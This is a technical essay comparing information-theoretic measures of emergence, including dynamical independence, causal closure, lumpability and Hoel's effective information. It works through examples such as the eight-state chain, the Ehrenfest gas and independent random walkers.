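The autonomy condition fails whenever the recording is complete and the forecast uses all of it. If an analyst computes V from the recorded parts, the parts' past already contains V's past, so adding V's past cannot improve the forecast. In a Markov system, where the next state depends only on the present one, the parts' present state is enough. Barnett and Seth derive this result themselves. A score that multiplies autonomy by dependence would then be zero, and one that adds them would measure only dependence.

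Seth's own version uses linear regression. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (Barrett, Barnett and Seth, 2010) sets out the calculation. One regression predicts V from past values of the parts, and another also includes past values of V. Autonomy is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first regression's error variance to the second's. If V is the average of the recorded positions, its past values are weighted sums of values that the first regression already includes, so the linear score is also zero when the same number of past values is used for V and the parts.

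The linear score can be positive when V is not a weighted sum of the parts. In the two-bit parity system, with the bits written as +1 and −1, V is the product of the bits. Neither bit is correlated with V's next value, so a regression on the two bits leaves an error variance of 1. V's present value has a correlation of 0.8 with its next value, so including it reduces the error variance to 0.36 and gives an autonomy of ln(1/0.36) = 1.02. Adding the product of the two bits to the first regression reduces autonomy to zero.

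Too short a history can also make the flock's centre of mass, V, look autonomous. If a regression includes one past position for each bird but two for V, the flock's velocity can be calculated only from V. Missing birds can have the same effect if V comes from a separate measurement of the whole flock.

Barnett and Seth accept that the 2010 measure relies on linear models not fully capturing the system. A positive score may still be useful, since it shows that V is a good summary for a forecaster who has only that model. But the claim is then about the model as well as the flock, so an analyst should check whether the score shrinks when the regression includes more past values and non-linear terms. The same applies to the downward causation that Seth reported in the flock, because V cannot improve a forecast of the parts either when the record of the parts is complete.

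### Dynamical independence

Barnett and Seth keep Seth's dependence condition but reverse it. They call V dynamically independent if the parts do not improve a forecast that already uses V's own past. In the simplest version, with one past value,

I(X<sub>t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub> | V<sub>t</sub>) = 0.

The test measures how much information the parts' present state adds about the macro variable V's next value, once V's present value is known. Seth (2010) counts a positive value towards emergence, while Barnett and Seth count it against, so the two criteria can rank the same macro variables in opposite orders. A positive value is also called leakage, because details of the parts affect the macro level.

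Take a system with three states, a1, a2 and B, where V merges a1 and a2 into a single macro state, A. If the system moves to B with probability 0.2 from either a1 or a2, knowing which of the two it is in does not change the forecast, so there is no leakage.

Now raise the probability for a2 to 0.4, and suppose that a1 and a2 are equally likely whenever the system is in A. Someone who sees only A should forecast a move to B with probability 0.3. Someone who sees the exact state can say 0.2 or 0.4. Writing H(p) for the entropy of an event with probability p, the parts add

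H(0.3) − ½[H(0.2) + H(0.4)] = 0.881 − ½(0.722 + 0.971) = 0.035 bits

when the system is in A. They add nothing when it is in B, which is a single state. If the system also leaves B with probability 0.3, it spends half its time there, and the average leakage is 0.017 bits per step.

Dynamical independence and unique information can disagree. When a flock copies its leader exactly, its average heading has no unique information. The average heading is still dynamically independent if the leader ignores the other birds, because forecasting it requires only its own past.

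The object types in the Game of Life had a positive Ψ but fail this test. The result of a collision also depends on how the objects line up, so knowing the exact board improves the forecast. Barnett and Seth show that in a deterministic system with discrete states, leakage equals all the uncertainty that V's past leaves about its next value, so V passes only if it predicts itself perfectly.

### Searching for independent macro variables

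When nobody has a candidate for V, Barnett and Seth search for one. They fit a linear model that predicts the parts from their own past, then use it to look for weighted sums of the parts with as little leakage as possible. The search starts from random weights, changes them slightly, and keeps the change if leakage does not rise. It repeats this until leakage stops falling, then starts again from new random weights. V can consist of several weighted sums, so the analyst runs the search for each possible number of sums.

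Barnett and Seth tested their search on a simulated system of nine variables in three groups. The first group, variables 1 and 2, influenced the second, variables 3 to 6, which influenced the third. They ran the search from 100 starting points for each number of sums, and it found zero leakage only with two sums and with six. These correctly identified the first group and the first two groups together. Some runs got stuck at higher leakage, and Barnett and Seth treat those results as a further description of the system. They could handle about 20 variables in a day on a workstation, or about 100 with a faster preliminary search.

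The search correctly found groups of parts that receive no influence from the rest of the system, but few people would call variables 1 and 2 emergent. Barnett and Seth prove that, after a suitable change of coordinates, any dynamically independent V becomes a group of variables that receives no information from the others. The criterion therefore does not distinguish a collective variable from an isolated or leading part, so an analyst has to check separately whether V combines many parts.

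The number of past values in the model matters even more. Barnett and Seth expect a linear model with one past value to have independent macro variables for almost all coefficients, whatever the number of sums. They expect none in models with two or more past values, except when the coefficients are special.

Suppose each of two birds moves to 0.5 times its own last position plus 0.3 times the other's, plus noise. The average of the two positions is then 0.8 times its last value plus noise, and the difference is 0.2 times its last value plus noise. Both are independent, although nobody designed the system to have a macro level. The equations for an independent variable may have no real solution, as Barnett and Seth warn for a closely related model. For example, if one bird moves to 0.5 times the other's last position and the other moves to −0.5 times the first's, both with added noise, no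 weighted sum of the positions is independent. But an analyst who fits a model with one past value will usually find independent variables, so a search is informative only if the data support that choice of model.

### Causal states and predictive efficiency

Computational mechanics, which the physicists James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi helped to develop, gives a more general way to decide which details matter for prediction. It puts two histories in the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. A process's ε-machine consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving between them and producing each observation. It is the simplest model that predicts as well as the entire past.

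Fair coin flips have one causal state, and the bit that keeps its value nine times in ten has two. The repeating sequence AABB has four, because a forecaster needs the last two letters to predict the next one. The entropy of the causal states is the statistical complexity mentioned earlier.

Shalizi and Cristopher Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, call a macro process emergent if it predicts itself more efficiently than the micro process does. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, describe a related measure of efficiency: the information a process carries into the future divided by the entropy of its causal states. (Barnett and Seth describe the numerator as the entropy rate, but that would make noisier processes more efficient.)

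Suppose a system consists of two unrelated bits. One keeps its value with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6. Together they provide 0.53 + 0.03 = 0.56 bits of information about the future and have 2 bits of causal-state entropy, so the efficiency is 0.28. The first bit alone has an efficiency of 0.53. Ignoring the second bit raises the efficiency because that bit adds a whole bit of causal-state entropy but only 0.03 bits of information about the future.

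This standard favors leaving out details that are hard to track, whether or not V is collective. In the parity system, tracking only the parity does not raise efficiency. The next row depends only on the present parity, so the complete row and the parity have the same two causal states and the same efficiency, 0.53. Parity is therefore not emergent by this standard, although it is in the 2020 theory based on unique information.

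### Informational, causal and computational closure

Rosas and colleagues use causal states to define three ways a macro level can be self-contained. They compare such a level to software, where the result of adding two numbers depends on the numbers and not on the details of the transistors.

A macro variable V is informationally closed if, once V's own past is known, the parts' past does not improve a forecast of V, however far ahead. When V is computed from the parts, this property is called dynamical independence.

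The test for causal closure compares two machines that predict a macro variable V. V's ε-machine groups V's own histories by what they predict about V's future, and the υ-machine groups the parts' histories in the same way. If the states of the two machines match one to one, V's past contains everything in the parts' past that helps predict V's future.

Computational closure means that the causal states of the parts determine V's causal states. An analyst could then obtain V's ε-machine by merging states of the parts' ε-machine, without inferring it from the macro data.

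Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together, so testing a recording for one also tests it for the other. They caution that causal closure guarantees the effects of interventions only if the record includes the whole system, or if the probabilities in the record would stay the same under intervention. Otherwise, the closure is "causal" only in Granger's sense, which is about prediction.

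When V depends only on the parts' present state, informational closure implies computational closure, but the reverse is not true. One counterexample has four states. The system moves from state 1 or 3 to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from state 2 or 4 to state 3 or 4. V is A in states 1 and 2, and B in states 3 and 4.

If all four states are equally likely at the start, V looks exactly like a series of fair coin flips. It has one causal state, so it is trivially computationally closed. But the exact state determines V's next value, so the leakage is 1 bit, the maximum for a two-valued variable.

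The example also shows that Barnett and Seth are wrong to say that a macro variable automatically passes their test if it is Markov. V behaves like a series of coin flips, which is Markov, but it fails the test completely. An analyst cannot establish closure from V's own record, however simple its behaviour looks, because detecting leakage requires comparing V with the parts.

### Lumpable Markov chains

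For Markov systems, closure is closely related to an older property called lumpability. A Markov chain is strongly lumpable if merging its states always gives another Markov chain, whose transition probabilities don't depend on where the system starts. It is weakly lumpable if the merged process is Markov for at least one distribution of starting states. The four-state example is only weakly lumpable.

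Strong lumpability holds exactly when any two states that V merges have the same total probability of moving to each macro state. In the three-state example, the only condition is that a1 and a2 are equally likely to move to B. They can differ in how often they move to each other, because those moves don't change V.

Rosas and colleagues prove that strong lumpability implies informational closure if the chain is stationary, can reach every state from every other, and does not cycle with a fixed period. Conversely, if V is informationally closed and Markov, the original chain is strongly lumpable.

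A closed V need not be Markov, however. Suppose a system cycles through a, b, c and d, and V merges a and b into A and c and d into B, so that V repeats AABB. Given only V's present value, the next is equally likely to be A or B, and the parts seem to add 1 bit. But V's last two values predict the next one perfectly, so the parts add nothing once both are included. Before concluding that V is not closed, an analyst should therefore check whether the parts still improve the prediction when more of V's past is included.

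Many recorded processes are not Markov, but their causal states always are, so researchers can apply the lumpability test to the causal states instead. This requires estimating an ε-machine from data, which Rosas and colleagues acknowledge is difficult for large systems.

### A gas in two chambers

Their example of a closed macro variable comes from the Ehrenfest model, a simple model of diffusion. A gas of n molecules occupies two connected chambers. At each step, one randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. The micro state lists which chamber each molecule is in, and the macro variable V is the number of molecules in the left chamber.

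If V is z, then at the next step it

- falls by one with probability qz/n,
- rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n, or
- stays the same with probability 1 − q.

None of these probabilities depends on which molecules are on the left. With 40 molecules, q = 0.5 and 30 on the left, V falls with probability 0.375, rises with probability 0.125 and otherwise stays the same. There are about 850 million ways to choose the 30 molecules, and these probabilities are the same for all of them. The chain is strongly lumpable, so V is closed in all three senses.

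A simulation of V needs to track only 41 macro states instead of about a trillion micro states, and it loses no accuracy. Setting V also gives as much control over the future number of molecules on the left as placing each molecule individually.

The result depends on the molecules being interchangeable. Suppose 20 of them are light, with q = 0.5, and 20 are heavy, with q = 0.1. V falls with probability 0.275 if the 30 molecules on the left include all the light ones, and with probability 0.175 if they include all the heavy ones. V is therefore no longer closed, although the separate counts of light and heavy molecules on the left are.

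In the original model, which includes no forces between the molecules, closure comes from this interchangeability. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that V contains enough information to forecast itself, but weak evidence of collective behaviour. Seth told Quanta Magazine that a useful coarse-grained description is not enough to define an emergent phenomenon, and that a definition should include something more about the relationship between levels.

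### Variables that pass trivially

Some variables pass because there is nothing for the parts to add.

| Macro variable | Why the parts add nothing | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | V's next value is already certain | V has zero entropy |
| Fresh random noise | Nothing predicts V | V's past has no information about its future |
| The complete state of the parts | V already includes every detail | V can be converted back into the full record |
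| A part that ignores the others | It depends only on its own past | A single part determines V |
| Any V in a noisy system, far enough ahead | Neither V nor the parts predict that far | V's past has no information at that time step |

Constants are hard to judge because V may be constant within one run but differ between runs. Rosas and colleagues compare two cellular automata on a ring of cells. Rule 150 replaces each cell with the parity of itself and its two neighbours, which preserves the parity of the whole row. Rule 60 uses the cell and only one neighbour, which always makes the row's parity even.

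After the first step, a single recording of either automaton shows a constant parity. Runs from many random starts show that the parity stores 1 bit about the starting row under rule 150 and none under rule 60.

Noise can also pass the test. In an example from Barnett and Seth, V is fresh noise that drives another variable, and it passes. If V instead includes a delayed trace of the noise in the other variable, V's own record still looks like pure noise, but V fails because the other variable's past helps to predict it. Barnett and Seth think it is useful for their test to find fresh noise, since an analyst can then separate it from the rest of the system. That is a sensible use of the test, but the noise should not count as an emergent process.

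Rosas and colleagues deal with constants and noise by comparing ε-machines. The ε-machine of a constant or of noise has a single causal state, so neither performs any computation in this sense. If V has the same ε-machine as the micro system, V describes the same computation in another form. Comparing ε-machines also prevents an analyst from counting two copies of one process as two emergent levels. It does not exclude a leading part with interesting dynamics of its own, so V still has to be compared with individual parts.

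### How much leakage to tolerate

Exact closure is probably rare in natural systems. Barnett and Seth therefore look for the macro variables with the least leakage, and suggest that leakage might count as small if it is not statistically significant. But significance depends on the length of the recording as well as the size of the effect. A better tolerance would depend on how the analyst wants to use V.

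A figure in bits is hard to interpret by itself. In the three-state example, the average leakage is only 0.017 bits per step, even though the probability of moving to B doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. V's present value gives 0.119 bits about its next value and the exact state gives 0.136, so an analyst who relies on V loses 13% of the available information.

Suppose a flock circles clockwise half the time and anticlockwise the other half, reversing at random about once in a thousand steps. One bird always signals a reversal one step ahead. The flock's current direction predicts its next direction well because the two are nearly always the same, so the signal adds only 0.011 bits per step on average. But the signal removes all the remaining uncertainty about the next direction and predicts every reversal.

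| System | Leakage per step | Share of the available information that V misses | Share of V's remaining uncertainty that the parts remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.017 bits | 13% | 2% |
| Flock with a signal before each reversal | 0.011 bits | 1% | 100% |

An analyst should report both percentages, because either one alone would make one of these systems look almost closed. The analyst should also set the tolerance before calculating them. The flock's direction misses only 1% of the information, but it is a poor macro variable for someone who needs warning of reversals.

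### Why failing to detect leakage does not prove closure

Barnett and Seth propose inferring independence when a statistical test fails to reject zero leakage. A short recording therefore makes it easier to infer independence, whereas in most tests of emergence it makes a positive result harder to obtain.

Suppose a recording of the three-state system includes 25 visits to a1 and 25 to a2, and the system moves to B after 5 of the visits to each state. The estimated leakage is zero, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two probabilities of moving to B runs from about −22 to +22 percentage points, so the data are compatible with true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4.

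With those true values and 50 visits to A, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 160 visits. If the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.22, it would take about 13,000 visits.

To support a claim of closure, an analyst should show that the upper confidence limit on leakage is below the tolerance. If the limit is above the tolerance, the result is inconclusive, even if the best estimate is zero.

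This is harder in large systems because the complete state of the parts has too many possible values to count. Testing one part at a time or using a linear model is not a safe substitute, because either method would miss the leakage if V's next value were the exclusive-or of two fresh coin flips among the parts.

Incomplete recordings also make V more likely to look closed. For a fixed V, recording another part or describing the parts in more detail can raise the true leakage but never lower it. A V that seems closed relative to 64 electrodes may therefore leak relative to the neurons beneath them. A claim of closure should name the recorded parts, as should a claim based on Ψ.

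Searching for V adds another bias, because the search tends to select variables whose leakage happens to be low in that recording. Barnett and Seth also suggest stopping the search once leakage is no longer significant, which would make it stop sooner when there are fewer data. As with a V learned by maximising Ψ, the final estimate should come from data that the search did not use.

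## Testing whether the macro description is the stronger causal model

A closed macro variable predicts its own future at best as well as the complete state of the parts does. *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, 2013) goes further and argues that the macro description of some systems is a stronger causal model than the micro description, even though the parts fully determine the macro level. Hoel and colleagues call this causal emergence. Rosas and colleagues use the same name for their theory of unique information, but they compare V with separate parts, not with the complete micro description as Hoel and colleagues do.

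### Effective information

The test starts with a transition table, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the present state. A microstate is the complete state of all the parts. A macrostate is a group of microstates that the macro description treats as a single state.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains the calculation. Imagine an experimenter who sets the system to each of its n states equally often and watches what comes next. Effective information, EI, is the mutual information between the state that the experimenter sets and the state that follows. If P<sub>i</sub> is the row of the table for state i, and P̄ is the average of all the rows,

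EI = H(P̄) − (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> H(P<sub>i</sub>).

Two properties of the table determine the result:

determinism = 1 − (average of H(P<sub>i</sub>)) / log<sub>2</sub> n

degeneracy = 1 − H(P̄) / log<sub>2</sub> n

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if every state leads to a completely random one. Degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same successor, and 0 if the successors are equally common overall. Determinism minus degeneracy is called effectiveness, and

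EI = log<sub>2</sub> n × (determinism − degeneracy).

A light switch that always works has an EI of 1 bit, and a dimmer with 256 distinct settings has 8.

Building the macro table requires a rule for setting a macrostate. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is to choose among the macrostate's microstates with equal probability. The experimenter also sets each macrostate equally often. The system shows causal emergence if the macro table has a higher EI than the micro table.

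### The eight-state chain

One of Hoel's examples is a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven at random. If it is in the eighth, it stays there. The macro description merges the first seven states into macrostate A and keeps the eighth as macrostate B.

At the micro level, seven rows have an entropy of log<sub>2</sub> 7 = 2.81 bits and one has zero entropy, so the average is 2.46 bits. All eight successors are equally common overall, so H(P̄) is 3 bits and EI is 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits. At the macro level, A always leads to A and B to B, so EI is 1 bit, a gain of 0.46 bits over the micro level.

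Aaronson's *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* uses a version without randomness, in which the first seven states all lead to state 1. The EI is the same, but the loss now comes from degeneracy.

| Description | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight states, seven of them moving at random | 0.18 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Eight states, seven of them leading to state 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
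| Two macrostates, A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Hoel and colleagues' example of six logic gates works like Aaronson's. Each gate switches on only if both its inputs were on. Grouping the gates into three pairs raises EI from 2.43 to 3 bits. If a pair counts as on only when both its gates are on, it is on in one of its four combinations. An event with a probability of one in four has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the three pairs together have 2.43 bits, the same as the EI before grouping.

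### What a recording of the chain contains

A run that begins among the seven states never reaches the eighth, so the macro variable is always A and the recording contains no information about what happens after B. A run that begins in the eighth state stays there. In either case, the mutual information between successive states is zero at both levels, and an analyst cannot estimate the gain of 0.46 bits from the recording.

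Runs from different starting points solve this problem. The analyst can estimate each state's row from the transitions that leave that state, then weight the rows equally. The analyst doesn't need to intervene, provided that the record includes everything that affects the next state.

However, equal weighting makes rare states as important as common ones. If only ten of 10,000 recorded transitions start in the eighth state, those ten determine half of the macro table, and each counts as much as 999 of the others.

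The plug-in estimator's upward bias also matters in short recordings. With 50 transitions from each of the seven states, the estimator overstates micro-level EI by about 0.07 bits. The macro estimate is exact because A never leads to B, so the estimated gain from the macro description is too small.

### Why ordinary mutual information cannot favour the macro level

Let X and X′ be the present and next microstates, and V and V′ the corresponding macrostates. Because each microstate determines its macrostate,

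I(X; V′) = I(V; V′) + I(X; V′ | V)

I(X; X′) = I(X; V′) + I(X; X′ | V′).

The last term in each line cannot be negative, so I(V; V′) can never exceed I(X; X′). This is a case of the data processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about anything else. (The last term of the first line is the leakage from the test for closure.)

EI can rise at the macro level only because the two levels use different distributions of present states. Setting each microstate equally often produces A seven times in eight. Setting each macrostate equally often produces the eighth state half the time and each of the others one time in 14. If both levels use the same distribution, the difference disappears:

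| Share of the time in each state | Micro information | Macro information |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 in each of the eight | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1/14 in each of the seven, 1/2 in the eighth | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The gain of 0.46 bits comes from comparing the micro value in the top row with the macro value in the bottom row. Aaronson calls this a normalisation issue and argues that the macro distribution should come from coarse-graining the micro one. In that case no system could show causal emergence.

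EI therefore cannot rise if every macrostate contains the same number of microstates, because the two distributions are then identical. For example, the parity of a three-bit row divides the eight possible rows into two groups of four. If parity persists with probability 0.9, EI is 0.53 bits at both levels, so parity is not emergent in the 2013 theory, although it is in Rosas and colleagues' theory.

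### Is the uniform distribution justified?

The micro EI depends on how finely the record divides the states. If the instrument could not distinguish the seven random states, it would record only two states, the EI would be 1 bit, and merging would gain nothing. If it distinguished 999 random states, the micro EI would be 0.01 bits and merging would gain 0.99 bits. Hoel presents this increase in the gain as a demonstration of how far the macro level can outperform the micro level, but it also means that recording irrelevant detail can create causal emergence.

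Hoel's main defence is that causation concerns what would happen under intervention, so how often each state occurs should not matter. A light switch controls its bulb just as well in a house where nobody touches it. He also argues that the intrinsic effect of setting a state should be measurable without counting the microstates behind it. *A primer on causal emergence*, a post on his blog The Intrinsic Perspective, replies that Aaronson's criticism misunderstands the theory.

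These are good reasons to study interventions, but they do not single out the uniform distribution. Hoel compares a system to a communication channel, whose capacity is the most information it can carry under any distribution of inputs. The eight-state chain has a capacity of 1 bit at the micro level, which an experimenter can reach by setting the eighth state half the time, without using the macro description. Hoel accepts that no macro model can exceed the channel capacity. Merging the seven states is therefore a useful way to identify an efficient set of interventions, but it does not give the system any causal power that the micro table lacks.

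### Which states may be merged?

The 2013 theory looks for the description with the highest EI. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and 20 states in about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup>. Hoel also allows a model to leave states out. In one example with eight states, six lead to any state at random, and each of the other two always leads back to itself. Keeping only those two raises EI from 0.63 to 1 bit. An analyst therefore has many descriptions to choose from, and can raise EI by dropping the states that are hard to predict.

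Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that interventions on the resulting macro variables can be ambiguous, and that coarse-graining does not commute with marginalisation, which here means leaving out intermediate time steps. Unlike with Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse rules, the result can therefore depend on whether one merges states before or after running the system.

A small change to the eight-state chain produces both problems. Suppose state 1 moves to state 8 half the time and otherwise to one of states 2 to 7, which move at random only among themselves. Merging the first seven states into A still raises EI, from 0.57 to 0.81 bits. But "set the system to A" is now ambiguous. The chance of moving to B is 50% if the experimenter sets the system to state 1 and zero for states 2 to 7, while the macro table gives the average, 7%.

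The macro model also mispredicts behavior over many steps. It applies the 7% chance of leaving A at every step, so it predicts that only 23% of runs starting in A will still be there after 20 steps. The actual figure is 93%, because a run that does not leave at the first step never leaves. An analyst should therefore check the macro table's predictions several steps ahead before interpreting its EI.

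In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) define emergence as an improvement in a specified attribute under a specified coarse-graining that meets stated conditions. This definition makes explicit that emergence depends on the choice of attribute and coarse-graining. They warn that the best coarse-graining found by a search may not be unique and may not count as emergent.

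### Is the gain causal?

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, asked whether causal emergence was a quirk of effective information. They examined a dozen measures of causal strength from fields including philosophy, psychology and statistics. Most combine two quantities. For a cause c and an effect e,

sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | not c).

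The philosopher Ellery Eells's measure, for example, is sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. Dividing Eells's measure by necessity gives the psychologist Patricia Cheng's measure, and dividing Eells's by sufficiency gives one based on the work of the philosopher David Lewis.

"Not c" has no definite probability until someone specifies the alternatives. Comolatti and Hoel illustrate this with a plant that dies because a friend forgets to water it. The Queen of England did not water it either, and under a uniform distribution, the Queen is as likely to water it as the friend is. They therefore compare the uniform distribution, the observed distribution, and a local distribution that includes only states similar to the actual one.

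The test system had 16 microstates and alternated between two groups of eight. Every measure except average effective information under the observed distribution showed causal emergence in some conditions. The data processing inequality rules out causal emergence for that measure.

The survey shows that the result does not depend on one formula. But the measures share the same components, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than a dozen independent confirmations. The test system was also designed to have a perfectly predictable macro level, however noisy its microstates were.

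Comolatti and Hoel mention a further objection, that EI measures how well a model explains a system and not what causes its behaviour. Hoel's example of a thermostat shows why the distinction matters. The room's temperature is necessary for a reading of 20°C, but the exact positions of its molecules are not, because many other arrangements would produce the same reading. This is a good reason to mention temperature when explaining the reading, but it does not show that temperature does anything that the molecules do not. Aaronson points out that reductionists already accept such explanations, for example that someone scratched their nose because it itched, even if physics governs every particle in the nose.

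### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, rebuilds the theory on sufficiency and necessity, which he treats as axioms of causation. Determinism generalises sufficiency, and specificity, defined as 1 minus degeneracy, generalises necessity. The score for a description is

determinism + specificity − 1.

This is the effectiveness from the earlier theory, without the factor log<sub>2</sub> n for the number of states. In the eight-state chain it rises from 0.18 to 1. Hoel also calculates a version directly from sufficiency and necessity, which rises from 0.14 to 1.

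Removing the size factor matters most when the groups are equal in size. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random within its starting group. EI is 1 bit at both levels, so there is no emergence under the 2013 theory. The new score rises from 1/3 at the micro level to 1 at the macro level. Hoel considers this an improvement and notes that the score rises even when both levels use the observed distribution.

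This answers Aaronson's objection about mismatched distributions, but only by changing the quantity measured. Both levels still carry 1 bit. The micro score is that bit divided by 3, the number of bits needed to specify one of eight states, and the macro score is that bit divided by 1. The gain therefore measures how much irrelevant detail the macro description removes.

Such a gain need not involve anything collective. For example, if one bit never changes and another is a fresh coin flip at every step, the pair has a score of 0.5. Ignoring the coin raises the score to 1, but the macro variable is then just the first bit. As with closure, an analyst has to check separately that no single part accounts for V.

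The new theory is stricter about which states can be merged. Hoel starts simulated random walks from every state, compares their movements at the micro and macro levels over five steps, and discards a coarse-graining if they differ at all. This test would exclude the altered eight-state chain. In a table estimated from data, however, sampling error will almost always produce some difference, so the analyst has to choose a tolerance.

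### How the gain is spread across scales

Hoel's 2013 theory picks out the one scale where effective information (EI) is highest. For example, *A Law of Emergence* (Chen, 2025) reports that EI peaks at blocks 16 spins wide in a simulated magnet. Hoel now assigns a contribution to each scale along a path that merges states step by step. The path ends at the description with the highest score or, if several tie, at the most detailed of them.

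In the eight-state chain, the path merges the seven random states in six steps. The score rises by about 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17 and 0.42, so the last step contributes roughly half the total gain. Hoel divides each gain by the total and calls the entropy of the resulting shares "emergent complexity". This entropy is zero if one step provides the whole gain and highest if all steps contribute equally.

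Hoel reports 1.67 bits for a system with no intermediate structure and 2.07 for a similar system with some. But the eight-state chain scores 1.99 bits, although its seven random states are interchangeable and no subgroup of them is special. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a system has meaningful intermediate levels. A more informative test would compare the score with that of a system of the same size whose merged states are interchangeable.

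Other paths could give different answers, and Hoel acknowledges that the theory does not yet include a way to combine them. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) describes the underlying difficulty that, if every scale counts, each event has an astronomical number of possible explanations.

### Using singular values instead of a search

In *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024) treat the transition table as a matrix and calculate its singular values, which avoids the search for a coarse-graining. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches or shrinks different combinations of states. If a singular value is zero, some different distributions of present states lead to the same distribution of next states.

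If N is the number of states, r the number of non-zero singular values and Γ their sum, the degree of emergence is

ΔΓ = Γ(1/r − 1/N).

ΔΓ is the average of the non-zero singular values minus the average of all of them. Zhang and colleagues call emergence "clear" if at least one singular value is exactly zero. The eight-state chain has singular values of 1, 1 and six zeros, so ΔΓ = 2(1/2 − 1/8) = 0.75.

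Across many artificial tables, Zhang and colleagues found that EI rises and falls with the logarithm of Γ. The method also identified the expected groups in several of Hoel's examples. But ΔΓ can exceed the improvement that merging achieves. For the six logic gates, ΔΓ is 2.23, but merging raises the average singular value only from 0.32 to 1 in the macro table.

A more serious problem is that this definition assigns more emergence to pure noise, where the present has no effect on the future, than to the eight-state chain. If each of the eight states leads to any of the eight with equal probability, the only non-zero singular value is 1 and ΔΓ is 7/8. Hoel corrects this by discarding the largest singular value, then subtracting the average of the remaining values from the largest of them. Noise then scores 0, and the eight-state chain scores 1 − 1/7 = 0.86, the same as its gain in sufficiency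 and necessity.

Both versions need a complete transition table, and filling in missing rows can create false emergence. Suppose a system has two separate four-state cycles, and the recording follows only one of them. The true table has eight singular values of 1, so ΔΓ is zero. If the analyst gives the four unvisited states identical rows, with every successor equally likely, the table has only five non-zero singular values and falsely shows clear emergence. Leaving out the unvisited states avoids this error but limits the result to the cycle in the recording.

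Estimated tables also have the opposite problem, because sampling error turns zeros into small positive values. Zhang and colleagues therefore count only values above a threshold, and call the result "vague" emergence. When they added noise to a table with four non-zero values and used a threshold of 0.2, ΔΓ fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. That example had a clear gap between large and small values. Where there is no gap, the analyst should report how the result changes with the threshold.

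Zhang and colleagues produce a macro table by grouping states with similar rows and weighting each state by how often the system visits it in the long run. This step assumes that the system can reach every state from every other. The eight-state chain violates that assumption, and its long-run frequencies depend on where it starts.

### Neural networks that learn a coarse-graining

Transition tables are impractical for systems with many parts or continuous readings. The Neural Information Squeezer (NIS) instead trains a neural network on a time series to find macro variables and a model of how they change. Its successor, NIS+, maximises EI directly. Yuan and colleagues report using NIS+ to find emergent macro variables in simulations and brain recordings.

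The recording has its own distribution of states, but EI requires a uniform one. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) defines the uniform distribution over the whole space of possible values. One way to approximate this is to give rare observations more weight, but this can't account for states that never occur in the recording. The other is to use the trained model to predict what would happen from those states, which assumes that the dynamics it learned hold outside the data.

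Suppose two networks learn from a run of the eight-state chain that stays in A. Both correctly predict that A leads to A, but one predicts that B leads to B, which gives it a macro EI of 1 bit, and the other predicts that B leads to A, which gives it a macro EI of zero. They fit the recording equally well, so their EI differs only because they extrapolate differently. Training for high EI would favour the first network whether or not its prediction about B was correct.

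With continuous variables, EI also depends on the range. If V keeps its value apart from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, its EI is about 4.6 bits over a range of length 1 and 5.6 bits over a range of length 2. An analyst who doubles the range beyond the recorded values raises EI by one bit without any new data. The analyst should fix the range in advance, preferably within the recorded values, and calculate the micro and macro EI over matching ranges.

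Yuan and colleagues report that maximising EI helps NIS+ make predictions outside its training data, which is useful to test on each new system. If the system can be restarted, the best test is to start it in states the network has not seen and compare the results with the network's predictions. Otherwise, the analyst can withhold the recordings from one region of states during training and test the network there, but this provides no evidence about states the system never visited.

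## Checking a positive result against controls and systems with known answers

A model with simple equations is a better test of whether a method works than a real flock, whose true emergence score nobody knows. An analyst can calculate the model's score exactly and knows which parts interact. Liardi and colleagues did this for random walkers on a line.

### Random walkers that ignore each other

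In the simplest version, every walker starts at zero and at each step moves by a random Gaussian amount, independently of the others. V is the centre of mass, the average of the N walkers' positions.

A walker's variance grows in proportion to time. V's value at time t therefore accounts for a fraction t/t′ of the variance in its value at a later time t′, and each walker accounts for t/(Nt′). With the Gaussian formula for mutual information, the whole-minus-sum score is

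Ψ = −½ ln(1 − t/t′) + (N/2) ln(1 − t/(Nt′)).

With ten walkers and a later time twice the earlier one, V accounts for half the variance in its later value, which gives 0.347 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Each walker accounts for 5% of the variance, which gives 0.0256 nats, or 0.256 nats for all ten. Ψ is the difference, about 0.090 nats or 0.13 bits.

The score is positive although no walker affects any other. The calculation uses the exact probabilities, so this is not an estimation error. The score is positive because, as with the slowly drifting parts earlier, one large share of the variance gives more information than ten small shares combined. The effect remains as more walkers are added, with Ψ approaching 0.097 nats.

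The first redundancy correction raises the score to 0.32 nats. Minimum mutual information assigns the walkers 0.0256 nats of shared information, although they are independent, and the correction adds this amount back nine times. The complete correction gives the same result because every walker carries the same amount of information.

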